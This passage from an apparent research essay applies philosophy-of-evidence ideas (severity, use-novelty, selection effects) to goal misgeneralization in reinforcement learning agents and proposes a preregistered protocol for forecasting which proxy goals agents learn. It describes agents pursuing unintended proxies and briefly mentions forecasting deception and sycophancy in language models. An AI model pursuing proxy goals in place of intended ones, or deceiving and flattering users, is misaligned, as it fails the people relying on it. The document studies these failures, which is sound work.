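Worrall also considers a scientist who correctly guesses the sodium wavelength. The guess does not support the wave theory, because the theory gave no reason for that value. Likewise, a dated forecast of an agent's goal supports a theory only if the forecaster derived it from the theory. Barnett's forecast about keys came from thinking about the rewards in a game he designed, so it does not support any theory of inductive bias.

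### Whether the test could have gone against it

A third account is based on how easily a false hypothesis could have passed the test. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) requires that the data fit the hypothesis and that such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Mayo calls a test that meets this standard severe.

A severe test can use old data. After someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, Mayo searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. Police then had the driver reverse into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had used the dent to find the suspect, but the dent was still good evidence because an innocent car was unlikely to match so well. A new prediction, however, may not be a severe test. A forecast that an agent will pursue a proxy is unlikely to fail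 in a game built to make it do so, even if the forecast is recorded beforehand.

Critics dispute whether severity is the right standard. Iseda (1999), in *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, denies that severity matches our intuitions about good tests better than a rule against using the same data twice. Worrall thinks another of Mayo's examples, in which a teacher averages a class's test scores and the same scores then support the average, is hardly a test of a hypothesis at all.

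The two accounts lead to much the same conclusion about goal misgeneralization. Enough runs of one agent can both suggest and support the description "this agent moves right", just as a set of scores can both suggest and support a claim about their average. But the same runs are poor evidence for a general theory of training, such as "networks learn goals that need only simple movements", if the theory's author would have changed what "simple" means to suit whatever the agent did.

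People can also fit explanations to failed forecasts. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a comet had caused worldwide catastrophes in biblical times. When a people that kept records hadn't mentioned the catastrophes, he inferred that they had suffered collective amnesia. Mayo contrasts this with the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers discarded photographic plates that seemed to contradict Einstein because the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. An examination could have shown that the mirror was sound, but Velikovsky would have inferred amnesia whether or not it had happened. If an agent fails to pursue the proxy that a forecaster named, the forecaster may reply that the agent was incompetent. That reply is fair only if someone runs a check that could have shown the agent to be capable, such as the brief retraining that Shah and colleagues' definition calls for.

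### Choosing the environment

Fitting an explanation after seeing the result is a separate fault from choosing an environment because it will show the effect. The explanation that a skin-lesion classifier had relied on rulers came after the result, but nobody had picked the pictures to produce that result. Barnett wrote his forecast before the result, but for a game designed to make the forecast come true. Recording a dated forecast before the test prevents only the first fault. To prevent the second, someone with no stake in the outcome has to choose the environments, or the researcher has to report every environment tried.

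Mayo's definition of biasing selection effects in *Severe Testing* (quoted in Mayo, 2025) covers the selection of data as well as hypotheses. In one form of data selection, which statisticians call "trying and trying again", a researcher keeps collecting data until the analysis rules out a value of zero. The researcher will probably rule out zero eventually, even if it is the true value.

Suppose that, in any environment of a certain kind, an agent has a 90 percent chance of learning a listed proxy as its goal according to theory A, and a 50 percent chance according to a rival theory. Someone picks one such environment without regard to the outcome, and the agent learns the proxy. The likelihood ratio, the probability of this result under A divided by its probability under the rival, is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which is weak support for A.

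Now suppose a designer builds one environment after another, discards those in which the agent learns the intended goal, and publishes the first in which it learns the proxy. If the designer tries up to five environments, the probability of finding a case to publish is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999 under A and 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.969 under the rival. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, and it falls to 1 if there is no limit on the number of attempts. The published case would look the same under either theory, so it is very weak evidence for A over the rival.

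The error grows with the number of such cases. A reader who treated ten of them as fair trials would calculate a ratio of 1.8^10, or 357 to 1 in favour of A. With up to five tries behind each case, the correct ratio is about 1.4 to 1. The discarded environments contain the missing information. If a designer reported one failure followed by one success, the ratio would be (0.1 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, which favours the rival by almost 3 to 1.

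Compare ten sealed forecasts, written down and locked away before training. Someone else chooses the ten environments, and the forecast each time is that the agent will learn the listed proxy. With h hits, the ratio is

0.9^h × 0.1^(10−h) / 0.5^10

Each hit multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8, and each miss multiplies it by 0.2. The number of possible orders of hits and misses is the same under both theories, so it cancels out.

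| Hits out of 10 | Probability of one such sequence under A | Under the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00048 | 0.00098 | 2 to 1 for the rival |
| 8 | 0.00430 | 0.00098 | 4.4 to 1 for A |
| 9 | 0.03874 | 0.00098 | 40 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 0.34868 | 0.00098 | 357 to 1 for A |

Seven hits out of ten count against a theory that predicted nine. The calculation also assumes that the ten results are independent. Ten small variations on CoinRun might provide little more evidence than one or two separate games would.

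Even a fair trial compares A only with the rival someone chose. Mayo's example is that a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black but hardly shows that 90 percent of swans are white. Similarly, eight hits and two misses favour A over a theory that predicts 50 percent, but they slightly favour a flat forecast of 70 percent over A. The probability of that result is 0.7^8 × 0.3^2 = 0.0052 under the flat forecast and 0.0043 under A. Someone who merely believed, as evhub and colleagues did in 2019, that networks usually learn a wrong objective might have made the 70 percent forecast.

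Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio does not reflect how a test was run. The calculation for the designer avoids this objection because it uses the probability of getting a publishable case. If the designer had reported every attempt, statisticians would still disagree about whether stopping at the first success should affect the verdict. They don't have that reason to disagree when the designer hides the failures, because the reader is then missing part of the data.

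Sealing a forecast does not prevent every kind of cheating. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who gathers evidence in secret, fits a theory to it and then publicly "predicts" it. A forecaster could easily do this with a public game by training an agent privately first, and the date on the forecast would not show what the forecaster had already seen. A forecaster who also runs the experiment could instead keep changing the training settings until the forecast comes true. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Finnur Dellsén's more general argument that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data that a theory accommodates than data it predicted.

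### Exploration, interventions and old cases

Preregistration means depositing a prediction, a method and a scoring rule before an experiment. Exploratory work does not need it if the aim is to show that something can happen, as it was for Koch and colleagues. Searching for an example does not make it invalid, just as Mayo's search for a matching tail fin did not invalidate the match. Exploration is also how people find hypotheses worth testing.

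Exploration becomes misleading when the same results also serve as the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear by chance. The correlations would need to be tested on new data before anyone relied on them. Researchers who explore training environments can at least report how many they tried and what happened in the rest, which would let readers correct for the selection even without a forecast.

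Others might say that researchers can confirm a mechanism by intervention, changing one thing and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This can be a severe test. If the CoinRun agent had been heading for the end wall, it would probably not have run through the wall every time Sharkey made it permeable. An intervention also resembles a sealed forecast in that its result is new, even in a familiar environment.

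But the wall test supports only a claim about what a trained agent does. It doesn't explain why training produced that agent, or what another network would learn. Similarly, Mayo says the eclipse results severely tested the bending of light but not the whole of general relativity. Interventions on training come closer to testing a theory of which goals networks learn. Koch and colleagues changed what the agent learned by placing some coins at random, and they had predicted the direction of the change. If they had also derived its size from a theory beforehand, the experiment would have tested a full advance prediction. A theorist who explains the size afterwards can easily adjust the explanation to fit it.

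A simple theory that explains many old cases also deserves credit. Astronomers already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein explained it, but Worrall counts it as strong evidence for general relativity because Einstein did not use it to build the theory. Mayo agrees in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018). Worrall's other example is the apparent backward motion of Mars, which people had known about for centuries. This motion follows almost directly from Copernicus's theory, because the Earth overtakes Mars on its way round the sun, whereas followers of Ptolemy had to add specially chosen circles to Mars's orbit to account for it.

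So if one measure of simplicity, calculated in the same way for every network, implied that the maze agent would go to the corner and that the other agent would follow colour, those results would be real evidence for it. But it would be hard to show that nobody had tailored the measure to them. Anyone proposing such a theory today has probably read about CoinRun, and may have adjusted the theory to fit without noticing. Worrall's answer is to check whether the result was needed to build the theory, which works for an equation but much less well for a verbal account. Setting some results aside while building the theory helps only if the theorist does not already know them.

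The old cases also reflect the bias of the people who chose them. Most of them show a failure, so the crude rule that agents always learn the proxy would explain most of them too. Old results are more useful when the failure shrank or vanished, as it did when training used more varied coin positions or longer gridworld episodes. For the published results to be strong evidence for a theory, it would have to explain those cases as well, without a separate adjustment for each.

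## Turning a generalization theory into a prediction that can fail

Before a theory of generalization can yield a forecast, the forecaster has to specify the candidate goals, the measure that ranks them, the network and training method, and any number the theory leaves open. Changing any of these can reverse the forecast.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of a maze environment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. The agent steers a mouse around an empty 11-by-11 room and earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, less a discount for delay. Its input is a three-layer grid marking the walls, the mouse and the cheese. If the cheese is in the top left corner in every training level, the agent learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the cheese is somewhere else. The maze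 is simple enough that we can work out what each theory would have implied.

### Goals and training methods

The obvious candidate goals are "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and "move up and left" is a third. Elliott and colleagues found a fourth in agents partway through training on levels where the cheese was sometimes in the corner and sometimes anywhere. These agents took a shortest path to the corner, and if any of the shortest paths passed through the cheese, they chose one that did. A forecaster who had listed only the cheese and the corner would have had to decide afterwards which goal this behaviour counted as.

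The training method matters as much as the list. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about agents that pursue a proxy and still pass training holds when training approximately maximizes the average return. They also prove that goal misgeneralization is impossible when training approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. This second result rules out an outcome, which few results in this field do. Friedl and colleagues' lemma about ambiguous training environments, for example, would fit an agent that went to the cheese as well as one that went to the corner. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that existing regret-based methods do not always get close enough to minimizing worst-case regret for their proof to apply, so a forecast about a real training run would need an estimate of how close the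 method gets.

### Simpler in which language?

Suppose a forecaster measures a goal's simplicity by the length of its shortest description. Whether the corner or the cheese is simpler then depends on the language used to describe them. If the language's basic words are moves, the corner is simpler, because "up or left" is about as short as a description can be, and following it takes the mouse to the corner from anywhere in the room. The cheese is simpler if the basic words are the layers of the input, because "the cell marked in layer three" picks it out, while the corner becomes "the open cell with walls above it and to its left".

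Information theorists usually reply that changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This limit is useful for long descriptions, but the goals in the maze take only a handful of words to describe, so the translation program could easily be longer than the difference in length between their descriptions.

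Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured simplicity with networks instead. They trained image classifiers of different widths to label drawings by a single cue, then counted the parameters in the smallest one that got less than 1 percent of its training examples wrong. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, no classifier they tried met that threshold, even with 273,000 parameters. When they trained classifiers on drawings in which all four cues pointed to the same label, the classifiers' preferences among the cues followed roughly the same order.

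Anyone can repeat this procedure before training the network whose behaviour they want to predict, although Scimeca and colleagues used it to explain preferences they had already reported. Applied to the empty room, it would probably rank the corner first. A network that ignores its input can move up or left at random using one adjustable number for each of the four moves, and it will reach the corner, though it wastes some steps against the walls. No such network can find cheese that might be anywhere. The forecaster would still have to decide how many wasted steps to tolerate. The ranking is also less clear in the original maze experiment, where an agent must find a path around inner walls to reach either goal.

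The step from simplicity to what a network learns is weaker than the measure itself. Scimeca and colleagues rely on an approximate bound from earlier work:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes the function f, K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants. The bound is only an upper limit on P(f), so it implies that complex functions are rare but allows simple functions to be rare too. It also describes random weights, not trained ones, and gives no odds without values for a and b. At most, a forecaster can use it to argue for an order of preference among functions.

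Langosco and colleagues' other criterion is how often a proxy gives reward along the way. It ranks the cheese and the corner equally, because both give reward at the same moment in training. If "move up and left" is on the list of proxies, it ranks highest, because the agent makes progress on it at almost every step. The forecast therefore depends on whether anybody thought to list it. Langosco and colleagues also give no rule for cases where one proxy is simpler and another gives reward more often, so their account allows either in those cases.

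### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) come closer to a formula in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the right label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). They generated artificial data with two features, set the predictivity of each, and made one more available by amplifying it.

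Their mathematical analysis covers a very wide network with two layers. If the network is linear, amplification makes no difference to which feature it relies on. If it uses ReLUs, a common kind of nonlinear unit, it relies more on the feature with the larger value of a × μ. Here a is the amplification and μ is a number that rises with predictivity:

ρ = ½[1 + erf(μ/√2)]

where ρ is the share of examples in which the feature alone gives the right answer. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature should therefore win once it is about 1.24 times as amplified as the other. That number could turn out to be wrong, which is what one wants from a theory. The derivation needs several approximations, though, and real networks are usually deeper. Hermann and colleagues found in experiments that depth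 increases the bias towards the more available feature.

Both the cheese and the corner predict reward perfectly in training, so a prediction about which one the agent will pursue would have to come from their availability. For images, Hermann and colleagues varied availability by changing the number of pixels an object covers. A standard image classifier favoured the larger of two objects, even when it was the less reliable one. The cheese covers one cell of the maze, but the size of the corner depends on what we count. It is one cell if we count only the corner itself, and 48 if we count the whole border wall, which helps the agent locate the corner. "Up and left" covers no cells, because it is not a feature of the image. The theory doesn't specify how to extend the measure to places and movements, so it can't predict which goal the agent will learn until someone chooses a way to do that.

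Availability is also hard to measure in ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, with backgrounds that partly matched the bird. The classifiers relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, so the researchers concluded that the background was more available. Availability inferred from reliance can't be used to predict that same reliance. They then tested their conclusion properly by shrinking the background or removing its colour, and the classifiers got better at recognizing birds whose backgrounds pointed to the wrong label.

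*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates availability from a sample of 500 training examples, using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a very wide network learns. This gives a definite number, but it rises with the correlation between the feature and the label, so it doesn't separate availability from predictivity. The calculation can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one. In the bird pictures, the fact that most of the birds were land birds acted as another shortcut, and a forecaster listing visual features would probably have overlooked it.

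### Theories about the course of training

In 2021, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described gradient starvation, in which a network that can fit its training examples with one feature learns little about the others because the remaining error is too small. For example, an agent that reliably reaches the corner gains nothing in training by noticing the cheese. So the goal the network learns first should keep it from learning the other, unless the two are about equally strong.

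Forecasting which goal that is requires a measure of strength. Pezeshki and colleagues define one for classifiers, but Hermann and colleagues object that it mixes predictivity with availability. Until someone supplies a suitable measure for reinforcement learning agents, the theory is consistent with either goal. Its account of how one feature suppresses another does have some support in these agents. Brown and Young retrained maze agents on a new object that shared one feature with the old one, and the agents learned to value the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

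Shard theory leads to a different answer for the maze. It holds that when a computation leads to reward, the agent becomes more likely to use it in similar situations, so a trained agent ends up with several drives that different situations activate. Training with the cheese in the corner would strengthen both heading for the corner and going to nearby cheese, so the theory suggests a mixture of the two. In 2023, Alex Turner, who helped develop the theory, made a forecast of this kind about a trained maze agent.

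Critics complained that the theory left words such as "motivations" undefined, so it was hard to tell what would contradict it. Turner replied that the intuitions behind the forecasts were informal, but that people could still grade the forecasts, at least informally. That works for a specific forecast such as "The agent goes to the corner region first and looks for cheese once it is there", which could clearly turn out false. "The agent sometimes pursues the cheese and sometimes goes to the corner" is much harder to refute, because it would fit an agent that took the cheese in 5 percent of levels and one that took it in 95 percent. Even a precise forecast mainly tests Turner's judgement if nobody else could have derived it from the theory.

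Singular learning theory has the most explicit formula of all. It concerns an idealized learner that spreads probability over every possible setting of a network's weights and updates it with each new piece of data. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. To a first approximation, the learner favours the region of settings with the lowest free energy:

F = nG + λ log n

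Here n is the number of episodes and G is the regret of the policy in that region. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the policy's complexity. It is low when a large share of nearby settings do almost as well. A simple policy can beat a complex one with lower regret while n is small, but the learner switches once n passes a critical value n*, where

n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in G)

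Elliott and colleagues estimated λ in 25 agents that trained with the cheese at a random place in 60 percent of levels. It averaged 28 while the agents moved up or left at random, 126 while they headed for the corner through any cheese on the way, and 329 once they went straight to the cheese. The last two values differ by about 203. If heading for the corner lost the agent an average of 0.05 points per episode, it would switch to the cheese after about 43,000 episodes. If it lost 0.01 points, the switch would take about 250,000. If the cheese were always in the corner during training, heading for the corner would lose no points and the agent would never switch. The theory therefore predicts that an agent trained this way will head for the corner, assuming that the order of complexity is the same under that training.

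These figures only illustrate the formula because, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has established how n relates to the steps of ordinary training. They tested two qualitative predictions instead. Regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and λ should rise at each drop. They observed both. Other researchers had already seen agents learn in stages, so the rise in λ is the more informative result. But to estimate λ, they chose the training settings in which the most runs went through two transitions. In other settings, the agents skipped the middle stage. The theory is consistent with this too, since the middle policy need not have the lowest free energy at any value of n. A better test would be to estimate λ and G first, then calculate in which settings agents will skip the middle stage.

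The theory also requires networks that already pursue each candidate goal, because λ describes the region around a particular solution. A forecaster can make these networks by training separate agents on levels that reward each goal unambiguously, but only for goals that someone has already listed. The forecaster would also have to say when λ will be measured, because it fell during the last stage in every run even though the agents' behaviour hardly changed.

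A forecaster can make most of these theories predict the corner by choosing a suitable language, footprint or list of goals. Checking whether a rule that fits one experiment also fits another is more revealing.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way.

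Published work gives reasons to expect this result and reasons to expect the opposite. Colour is already present in the pixels, whereas a network has to compute shape, and Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts lead to the same expectation. But Brown and Young cite earlier findings that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, classify objects more by shape than by colour.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. Suppose the two disappear independently, and an agent with no colour preference goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It would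 take the gem 65 percent of the time. The 89 percent figure is still well above this, but comparing it with 50 percent exaggerates the preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and pure colours, in which both objects were always visible. This cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In each experiment with a yellow line, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested them all on the same 1,000 levels. Agents crossed an invisible object on their way to the line about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

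Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, although several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The paper shows this spread in scatter plots without a summary number, but the spread is wide enough that one agent could not have represented the group.

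Their explanation is that the agents learned to detect the line through one of the image's three colour channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both of those channels. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line and goes for the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel can see both objects and tends to prefer the line, which has the right shape. Which channel an agent uses is largely a matter of chance.

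The explanation works fairly well. Among agents trained on a black background, the choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But it failed once, when Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, which was visible only in the red channel, and expected no misgeneralization. Offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why.

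Brown and Young's agents usually chose objects by shape. The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes, before using longer training sequences. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

| Experiment | Network | What the network received | Trained on | Preference |
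|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | IMPALA, a deep convolutional network | 64-pixel image of mazes up to 25 by 25; in the largest, objects of 1 to 4 pixels | Yellow line | Colour, in 89 percent of trials |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | The same | 64-pixel image of a 5-by-5 maze; about 13 pixels per cell | Yellow, red or white line | Mostly colour against a red line; divided against a green one |
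| Brown and Young | Shallower convolutional network, with three such layers | 128-pixel image of an 8-by-8 maze; 16 pixels per cell | Red, blue or black cross, diamond, plus or ring | Usually shape |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Three kinds of image classifier | 64-pixel drawings | Labels that fitted colour, shape, size and orientation equally well | Colour, almost always |

"Shape" and "colour" are too coarse as categories. Brown and Young fitted latent policy gradients, a model of how training affects preferences, to the choices of all 298 of their agents. The fitted model gives each feature a strength: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The shape is stronger than the colour in ten of the twelve training objects, all except the red and blue diamonds. Black may be weak because the walls were also black. Because the strengths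 were fitted to the agents' choices, they don't count as a prediction of those choices.

A forecaster who had published the rule "networks prefer colour, because it takes fewer parameters" would have been right about Langosco and colleagues' agent, but wrong about most of Brown and Young's and about the agents that chose the green line. The rule "networks prefer shape" fits the original maze poorly. A third rule, that shape wins whenever the objects are large enough for the network to distinguish their shapes, fits both the original maze, where objects were sometimes a single pixel, and Brown and Young's experiment, where they filled 16-pixel cells. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, however, the cells were about 13 pixels across, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The third rule can account for this only if the threshold lies between 13 and 16 pixels, or if the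 result is due to some other difference between the experiments, which also varied in their networks, colours and shapes.

The idea that agents rely on one arbitrary colour channel was devised for the second experiment and also fits the first. It seems to fail for the agent trained on a red cross, since red occupies a single channel. But a defender could reply that, against a pale floor, red and blue objects both appear as dark patches in the green channel. An agent using that channel could tell them apart only by shape, whereas an agent using the blue channel would detect only the red object. This explanation may be true, but it was added after the result and could have accommodated either outcome.

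Neither singular learning theory nor gradient starvation yielded a forecast for any of the three cases, because nobody had measured the complexity or the strength of the features for these networks. So no theory, as originally stated, would have predicted all three correctly.

The second experiment also requires a different kind of forecast, the share of seeds that will learn each goal. One such forecast follows easily from symmetry. Against a black background, yellow is equally bright in the red and green channels, so any measure that treats the channels alike implies that agents will split about evenly between a red line and a green one. The split was roughly even, although many agents had no strong preference, and those that preferred the red line became somewhat less competent.

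An uneven split between two goals is much harder to forecast. If we treat the idealized learner's probabilities as shares of seeds, which nobody has justified, then in singular learning theory two goals that earn equal reward would split the seeds n^d to 1, where n is the number of episodes and d is the difference in λ. With 10,000 episodes, a difference of 1 gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1, and a difference of only 0.15 gives an 80–20 split. Elliott and colleagues' estimates of λ had standard deviations of 6 to 85 within a single stage of training. Estimates that rough can sometimes rank two goals, but they can't predict the share of agents that will learn each.

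Scimeca and colleagues' measure could be tested more fairly than it was above, where the figures came from a different network and different shapes. A cross may well take fewer parameters to recognize than a diamond. Someone could use narrower versions of Brown and Young's network to measure how many parameters red, crosses and diamonds each require, then retrain the red-cross and red-diamond agents with 100 seeds each. If the measure is a good guide, nearly all the agents in each group should follow whichever of their two cues took fewer parameters. If the choice of colour channel determines which cue an agent follows, the cue should vary by seed in both groups. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

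## Designing and scoring a preregistered test

Retraining the red-cross and red-diamond agents with many seeds would test one measure of simplicity in one maze, where the behavior of one agent of each kind is already public. To test a whole theory, researchers need environments whose results nobody knows yet and rules that keep them from biasing the test in the theory's favor, deliberately or by accident.

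### Six conditions for a fair test

Each of these conditions rules out a different way for a worthless theory to look successful.

1. The prediction has a date. The forecaster deposits it with someone else before anyone has seen the result, so that nobody can pass off a later explanation as a forecast.
2. The prediction follows from the theory by a procedure that another person could repeat. If only the theory's author can produce the forecasts, their success may reflect the author's good judgement.
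3. The forecaster did not choose or plant the correlate, and nobody selected the environment for its outcome. This excludes games built to make the forecast come true, and failures picked out from many unreported attempts.
4. The environments are new to the theory. If its author used results from them to build or fit it, the theory may only be returning what went into it.
5. The scoring rule, the baselines and the pass mark are on record beforehand, because most sets of forecasts look good by some measure.
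6. The result becomes public whichever way it falls. Otherwise readers see a string of successes that luck alone could have produced.

None of the cases from 2021 and 2022 meets all six. Even Barnett's forecast about keys fails at least the second and third.

### Three separate roles

Dividing the work among a builder, a forecaster and a trainer makes most of these conditions easier to meet. The builder makes the environments and records every correlate in them, the forecaster predicts the outcome from the training set-up, and the trainer trains and evaluates the agents. The forecaster then can't plant a correlate or adjust the training to suit the forecast, and the builder can't quietly drop environments with unwelcome results.

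Prediction contests already work somewhat like this. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which an organizer publishes data for the teams to learn from and keeps the test answers secret. In a test about goals, the answers would be even safer from leaks, because they don't exist until someone trains the agents.

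The builder has the hardest job. To avoid inventing games that are bound to show the failure, the builder could draw games at random from a collection made for another purpose, then apply a written rule, such as Shah and colleagues' suggestion to vary each feature that stayed fixed in training. The builder should not train any agents and should record every draw, including unusable games. A script can find the features that coincide with reward in, say, at least 95 percent of training levels, but it will miss any feature that nobody thought to encode.

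The work then goes in this order:

1. The three parties agree on the scoring rule, the baselines, the pass mark and the rule for identifying an agent's goal, and deposit them with a public registry.
2. The forecaster deposits the theory's procedure, with every measure and constant it uses.
3. The builder draws the environments and deposits a sealed list of correlates and a sealed set of test levels.
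4. The trainer settles the network, the training method and the seeds, looking only at reward on training levels.
5. The forecaster receives the training set-up and deposits the forecasts. The people who supply the baselines do the same.
6. The trainer trains the agents, checks their skill and runs them on the test levels.
7. Someone outside the three roles scores the forecasts and publishes everything.

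The forecaster deposits the procedure before the builder draws any environments, so the forecaster can't tailor it to them. Somebody else can then carry out the procedure, so the forecaster never needs to see the environments and can't rehearse the experiment in private. For a theory that exists only in words, the best available protection is a short deadline.

Some procedures, such as the one for singular learning theory, need their own trained networks. The rules can allow this, but they should forbid training an agent on the ambiguous levels and then observing its behavior when the correlate no longer matches the goal, since that is the experiment being predicted.

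### Whether to give the forecaster a list

Giving forecasters a list of possible goals can reveal much of the answer. In CoinRun, a forecaster asked to choose between "go to the coin" and "move right" learns from the question that the coin's position matters. Without a list, forecasters have to think of the proxy themselves, as a safety engineer would, but it is much harder to judge whether their answers are right or estimate how often a guess would be right.

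When the forecaster chooses from a list of candidate goals, the builder could offer two for each environment, the intended goal and one proxy drawn at random from the sealed list of correlates. A builder who instead picked the most suspicious correlate would be giving the forecaster a hint. The forecaster gives a probability for each candidate. Many of the proxies will be goals that hardly any agent would pursue, so a forecaster could do well by always naming the intended goal, and a theory has to do better than that. To test whether a theory can rank proxies, the builder can draw two of them and leave out the intended goal.

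In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) give language models a task of this kind. The forecaster receives a sample of training data, a description of the model to be trained and the name of a failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that training will noticeably increase that failure. The forecaster knows what to look for from the name and ten sample questions. For failures that nobody has named, Chen and colleagues suggest asking only whether the data will cause any misbehaviour.

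In a test without a list, the forecaster would write down up to three proxies for each environment and give each a probability. A prediction like "The agent will pursue something on the right" is too vague to score, so each entry should come with code that alters the relevant feature in a test level. The trainer can then test every proxy the forecasters named and every proxy on the builder's list. For example, a forecaster who had named the inventory display in the keys game would have supplied levels with the display moved or removed.

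No one can calculate how often a guess would succeed in this version, because the number of possible proxies is unlimited. The scorer therefore has to compare the theory's forecasts with those of people and language models who name proxies under the same rules. When the environments are similar, the scorer can also shuffle the forecasts among them. If the forecasts succeed as often after shuffling, they capture a general tendency of agents but nothing specific to each environment.

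One set of training runs can serve both versions if the forecaster deposits an unaided forecast before opening the list and a second forecast after reading it. The difference between the two scores measures how much the list helped.

### Pilot runs

The trainer needs pilot runs to check that the agent learns to get around a maze, because until it does, its behavior can't reveal a goal. The trainer can check this from training reward alone, so the test levels can stay sealed. Hofman and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tried out a preregistration form on six doctoral students. They gave the students survey data with the outcomes shuffled, so that the students could examine each variable without seeing how the variables were related.

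A trainer may still have to change the plan. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template that allows changes if the rule for making them is registered first. For a maze agent, the rule might be to train for another 50 million steps if reward is below 90 percent of the maximum after 200 million. Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many versions they tried before registering. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a machine-learning paper with a detailed log of its predictions, discloses that one set of numerical predictions was made after two pilot runs but before the main experiment. Readers can give those predictions less credit than ones made before any results.

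Pilots also use up seeds that could have tested later predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a network retains through pretraining, set aside three seeds before training networks with them. It then trained the networks but did not inspect them, so that later predictions about them could still fail.

### Skill, and how to read a goal off behaviour

An agent that fails to reach the cheese may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be unable to find its way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks to separate these cases. They confirmed that the agents still earned a high return on levels where the intended goal and the proxy coincide. On levels where the two differ, they measured the return the agents would have earned if the proxy had been the real goal. Low true return with high proxy return indicates a wrong goal, but if both are low, the agent has probably lost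 its skill.

A protocol has to specify what happens to agents that fail the check. *Natural Ungrokking* puts predictions that its validity checks made unscoreable in a separate category, and never counts them as passes or failures. A forecaster who chose what went into this category could use it to avoid failures, so a fixed threshold should determine what belongs there. The parties should also set a maximum number of unscoreable results, above which the whole test is void. Leaving out unskilled agents can bias the result too, because the training that weakens a proxy may also leave more agents stuck, as Shimi suspected in CoinRun. Reporting the scores with and without those agents would show how much leaving them out changes the result.

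Brown and Young instead keep "reached neither object" as a third outcome and use their model to predict how often it will occur. This suits theories that make predictions about skill, but a theory about goals alone would lose points for failures it isn't meant to predict.

The rule for identifying a goal needs numbers too. Suppose the trainer runs each agent on 100 levels that place the cheese and the corner equally far from the start. An agent counts as unskilled if, on more than 20 levels, it fails to reach either place within 200 steps. Otherwise, its goal is whichever place it reaches first on at least 70 levels, or mixed if there is no such place. The trainer should also run levels with the cheese invisible, as Shah and colleagues did with the coin.

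Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. If the trainer chose it after seeing that an agent had gone to the corner on 66 levels, the choice could decide whether the forecast counted as right. The parties also have to agree on how to score a forecast that named only one place if the agent turns out to have a mixed goal. In their directional score, Brown and Young leave out any pair of objects that the agent chooses at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

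### What held-out data protects against

The standard defence against overfitting in machine learning is to fit a model to part of the data and check it once on the rest. A theory that scores well on held-out data may still need a preregistered test.

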